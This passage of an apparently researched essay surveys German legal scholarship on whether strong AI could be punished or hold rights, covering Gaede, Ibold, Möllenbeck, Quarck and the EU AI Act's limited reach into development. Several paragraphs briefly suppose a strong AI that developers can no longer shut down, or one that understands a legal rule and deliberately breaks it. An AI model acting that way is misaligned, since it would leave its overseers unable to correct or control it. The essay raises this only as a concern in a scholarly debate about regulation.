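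Her comparison is serious, but it depends on people treating these machines responsibly, which is in question. In the same interview she called the mass farming of animals indefensible and said there is no doubt that the animals suffer. If people treat animals this way despite knowing that they suffer, it is optimistic to expect better for machines whose feelings are in dispute and whose owners can easily copy them. The ban on breeding animals with painful defects also shows that a legislature can forbid the creation of certain lives without declaring any existing life worthless. Her argument therefore works against a blanket ban, but less well against a rule that nobody may create such a system without showing how it would fare.

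Another worry, which Wendland raised with reference to China, is that a country that holds back will leave the field to its rivals. As a partial answer, Rostalski supported an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have more technical experts than the German Ethics Council, alongside lawyers, ethicists and representatives of religious views. Its inspectors would have no way to measure consciousness as nuclear inspectors measure uranium, but they could measure the computing power used to train a system.

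### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can be compared with Gaede's subtitle, which concerns regulating AI beyond its application, though the Act is not evidence of his influence. Most of the Act is product law. A company's duties begin when it places a system on the market or puts it into service, and organisations that use the system have their own duties. The Act as adopted does not apply to research, testing and development before that point, except for tests under real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

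The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply earlier in development. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will be met, which can be before training ends. It must test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, expressly including those that come from development. But it needs no permit to start training, and a company that kept a model purely for research could rely on the exemptions.

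The Act therefore covers use thoroughly and development in part. It protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so it has no rule on creating a being that might deserve protection. A laboratory that made one of Reißmann's virtual humans for its own research and never marketed it would probably fall outside the Act. In 2019, Reißmann found no German offence that covered the copying either, so if the laboratory used the American start-up's method, prosecutors could charge it with killing the customer but not with making the copy.

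## How German legal scholarship has received the book

Nomos advertised Gaede's book in *Recht und Moral als soziale Praxis* (2019), an issue of the legal philosophy journal RphZ that appeared in the same spring as the book. According to the advertisement's summary, the development of AI is heading towards rights for robots, and certain forms of strong AI could make moral claims even under today's prevailing justifications for norms. Gaede considers it legitimate to punish such an AI and to avert dangers from it, but he doubts that the law will remain enforceable against it if states keep to their current AI strategies. He therefore wants society to start monitoring research on strong AI now and to regulate it democratically, even where no concrete application is in view.

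"Beyond its mere application" thus refers mainly to research. The publisher wrote this text to sell the book, and it gives Gaede's conclusions with few of his reasons. Still, it shows that he leans towards yes on both questions in his title, at least for strong AI.

Web searches turn up no review of the book, though a law journal may have printed one. The best evidence of its reception is therefore how later authors cite it.

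### Two citations in Ibold's study

Victoria Ibold cites the book at least twice in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, the thesis with which she qualified as a professor in Munich, and disagrees with Gaede both times. Her bibliography lists no other work under his name. Gaede is also one of fourteen editors of the series in which her study appeared, but this does not show how she or the other editors view his book.

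Ibold first cites Gaede's book on page 201, where she explains which machines she will examine. She distinguishes systems that engineers can build now or in the foreseeable future from systems that are still hypothetical. She remarks that legal scholars often choose the hypothetical ones, and her first example is Gaede, from page 24 onwards. She accepts that lawyers should also think about what might exist one day, but she considers a debate about thinking machines premature. She wants lawyers to work out first what today's learning and partly opaque technology means for existing responsibilities.

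This dispute is about what legal scholars should work on first, and it depends on how far away strong AI is. Ibold took account of literature up to September 2023. To show how limited AI was, she noted that the algorithm steering a self-driving car cannot play Go. Single models can now do a much wider range of work, so her example is weaker evidence than it was, though a wide range of abilities doesn't prove that a system thinks. The advertisement also suggests how Gaede might reply. He points out that research concentrates on weak AI but advances strong AI as well. If so, strong AI may arrive while lawyers are still dealing only with weak AI.

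Ibold cites the book a second time on page 270, where she discusses the difference between people and machines. She argues that only humans can be criminally responsible, and she defines a human as anyone born of a mother. She rejects the view that it makes no difference whether a being is born or made by a developer. In the footnote, she attributes to Wigger the argument that people create both humans and AI systems, and adds that Gaede argues similarly on page 40.

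Gaede may need this point for his thesis about moral claims, to answer the objection that a machine has no claims against its makers because they built it for their own purposes. Parents who have a child so that someone will take over the farm don't own the child. If this is how Gaede uses the comparison, Ibold's definition does not refute him, because a being could have moral claims without being human.

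Ibold treats punishment and rights for AI as separate questions. Her thesis is about whom the law can command and hold responsible, and she explains in another footnote that calls to open the constitution to rights for AI do not affect it. She therefore contradicts Gaede on punishment but could consistently accept his view on rights.

### Why most authors reject punishing AI

In his May 2026 review, Spilgies reports that most monographs reject criminal responsibility for AI itself, both under current law and as a reform. He lists Lohmann (2021), Woltmann (2022), Ibold (2024), Schäfer (2024), Preetz (2025) and Simmler (2025). Simmler's position is notable because in 2017 she and Markwalder thought that people might one day expect robots to obey norms, and hold to that expectation even after a robot had broken one.

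Ibold notes that many authors say only that robots are not "currently" responsible, which she thinks leaves too much open. Simmler and Markwalder make responsibility depend on how human a robot appears to others. Ibold objects that a smiling humanoid robot or a chatbot such as ChatGPT might already meet that test. Hilgendorf compares a robot's program to a human will because people also follow rules. Ibold replies that all technology follows rules, so by this reasoning a lamp would be acting when it lights up.

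Her first argument against punishing AI is that it would relieve the people behind it of responsibility. German criminal law allows people who share a task to rely on each other to do their part properly, unless they have reason for doubt. A surgeon, for example, need not check everything the anaesthetist does. If the law treated an AI system as responsible for its own part, a manufacturer could likewise rely on it, or argue that the system's decision had broken the link between the manufacturer's mistake and the injury. The e-person of civil law, by contrast, is meant to make compensation easier to obtain. Convicting the machine would not make it easier to punish the manufacturer, since nobody may be punished for another's guilt.

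Ibold also describes how people respond when technology fails. If a printer repeatedly fails to print, its owner eventually gives up on it and turns to the manufacturer, whom the owner still expects to put things right. Hilgendorf thought that inflicting some harm on a robot might make sense if the robot learned by itself and reprogramming it was no longer sensible. Ibold replies that even if a system learns during operation, developers can take it offline and retrain it.

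This is convincing for existing products, but for strong AI it assumes that developers will still be able to take the system offline. Gaede's worry about enforcement suggests that he would not take this for granted. But if developers could not shut the system down, it is hard to see how a court could carry out a sentence either. In that case, the argument that people must keep control supports his call to regulate research more than it supports punishing the machine.

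Ibold bases her second argument on the constitutional guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, which also declares human rights the basis of every human community. From this she infers that law is by its nature an order among humans, and that only they can be culpable. Companies are no exception in her view, because people act for them and have to fulfil their duties. The criminal lawyer Luís Greco relies instead on the difference between minds and machines. He argues that a machine cannot know what pain is or understand what it means to lose years of one's life in prison. Ibold agrees with him but concedes that nobody can prove it, and she prefers the constitutional argument.

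If she is right, not even a constitutional amendment could allow the punishment of a strong AI. But Article 1 governs how the state treats human beings, and it doesn't obviously follow that the state may never address a command to anyone else. The rule against punishment without culpability protects a defendant from the state. Applying the same rule to a machine would not in itself take protection away from a person.

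Other authors set conditions that a machine might in principle meet. Ibold reports that Jan Joerden would require a robot to be able to say whether it had judged its behaviour to be forbidden, and why. In 2013 Joerden did not expect robots to be able to do this in the foreseeable future. Chatbots now produce such explanations on request, so the dispute is now about his further condition, that the robot must understand the legal text and the values behind it.

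Lohmann thinks that society may come to accept AI systems as equal members, but that they would usually have an excuse for unlawful behaviour. Such behaviour would normally result from a technical malfunction, which she compares to the mental conditions that exclude culpability in humans. The comparison works for a robot that misreads a sensor, but less well for a strong AI that functions as designed, understands the rule and decides to break it.

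### Möllenbeck's proposal to reprogram machines

Two dissertations published in 2025 depart from the majority view. In one of them, *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Criminal Law for Machines"), Lisa Möllenbeck starts from the responsibility gap that self-learning systems can leave. She concludes that AI is still too different from humans to commit offences itself, but she also finds a "retribution gap", because people feel a need to see the AI punished, and considers a separate statute.

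She examines the usual purposes of punishment and finds that only one fits machines, namely influencing the offender to behave differently in future. Her solution is reprogramming, which the state would either carry out itself or order the manufacturer or programmer to carry out. She assigns this to a state disciplinary regime and does not want it to count as criminal punishment.

In *Lisa Möllenbeck*, a review in the criminal policy journal *KriPoZ*, Schiemann (2026) questions whether people feel this need for punishment. She also criticises the lack of a technical explanation of how a sanction would change a machine's behaviour. Her main objection is to the disciplinary regime, because disciplinary law protects an institution against breaches of duty by its own members, as when a public authority disciplines a civil servant. A care robot or a trading program belongs to no such institution.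 Schiemann prefers another idea that Möllenbeck mentions, a form of liability law combined with a right of control, and credits her with going beyond a simple rejection.

The objection seems right, and the proposal may not need a new branch of law. Product safety authorities can already order a company to correct or recall a dangerous product. If the state orders a manufacturer to change a robot's software, the manufacturer has to obey, and calling the order a sanction against the robot adds little.

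The idea is also older than Möllenbeck's book. Spilgies recalls that the philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed reprogramming as a punishment in 2008, and that the criminal lawyer Sascha Ziemann objected to it on constitutional grounds and was troubled by how casually Matthias treated punishment. This concern looks exaggerated for a machine without interests. But if Gaede is right that some strong AI could make moral claims, the state would be rewriting the mind of a being that may have a right to be left as it is, and would need to show more than that reprogramming works.

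### Quarck's case for an e-person in criminal law

Lasse Ferdinand Quarck goes further than Möllenbeck, arguing in his prize-winning dissertation at the University of Kiel that the law should make strong AI an e-person and hold it criminally responsible. He starts from the same responsibility gap, which he considers intolerable because people would lose trust in the law. He argues that strong AI can act, since it pursues aims and is aware of consequences, and that it can be culpable. Parliament could create this status in the Criminal Code or in a separate code for AI, without making machines equal to humans.

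Quarck's remedy doesn't fit the problem well. Self-learning systems can already cause harm for which nobody is guilty, but he limits responsibility to strong AI, which he expects to take several more decades. Adopting his proposal now would not change those cases.

Spilgies concentrates on Quarck's inconsistency in treating intelligence, intention and culpability sometimes as real properties of a machine and sometimes as labels that society attaches to it. For example, Quarck calls intelligence a social fact that depends on context, but also suggests measuring it with an IQ test. Quarck has a partial defence, because courts also infer a defendant's intention from outward signs without inventing it. But then he has to show that the machine has the inner state, and not only that society is ready to ascribe it.

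Quarck has more trouble with free will. He holds that an AI cannot be culpable if its behaviour is demonstrably determined, so he simply assumes that autonomous robots are not determined. Yet he relies on programming to prevent dangerous surprises, and later praises reprogramming as a highly effective sanction. Spilgies goes too far in thinking that an AI which is unpredictable by nature cannot be reprogrammed. Developers can retrain a system without being able to predict each of its decisions, as Ibold's reply to Hilgendorf implies. But Quarck cannot easily treat the machine as free when a court blames it and as an adjustable device when the state carries out the sentence.

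Near the end of the book, Quarck doubts that a sanction against AI would be criminal punishment. He reasons that the AI would not be an equal member of society, so the disapproval expressed in a sentence would weigh less than it does for a human. He suggests preventive measures or a new kind of sanction instead. Spilgies considers this the book's central contradiction, because Quarck had argued at length that criminal responsibility was necessary. Quarck's position here is also close to that of Möllenbeck, who wants to change the machine's behaviour without calling this punishment.

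Neither review mentions Gaede. Spilgies could have, since he names other authors who favour sanctions for AI and criticizes Quarck for overlooking basic literature, including Matthias and Ziemann. But Gaede's book is short, its main demand concerns research if the advertisement is accurate, and both reviewers were discussing other people's dissertations. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that the book has had little influence.

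### The separate debate about rights

Not all authors who reject punishment for AI also reject legal status for it. Spilgies notes that Woltmann, in a book on social robots, opposes criminal responsibility for AI but then discusses partial legal status. Hawighorst's Tübingen dissertation, *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), examines possible grounds for granting AI the status of an "ePerson". Lawyers also discuss whether AI could hold constitutional rights and whether rights for nature offer a model.

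The constitutional lawyers whom Ibold cites disagree about whether only human beings can be legal subjects. Rupert Scholz reads the guarantee of human dignity as reserving that status for them, which excludes animals, things and parts of nature. Jan-Erik Schirmer and Jens Kersten criticize this focus on humans. Gaede's thesis that strong AI could make moral claims belongs on their side, although a moral claim does not become a constitutional right until a court or parliament recognizes it.
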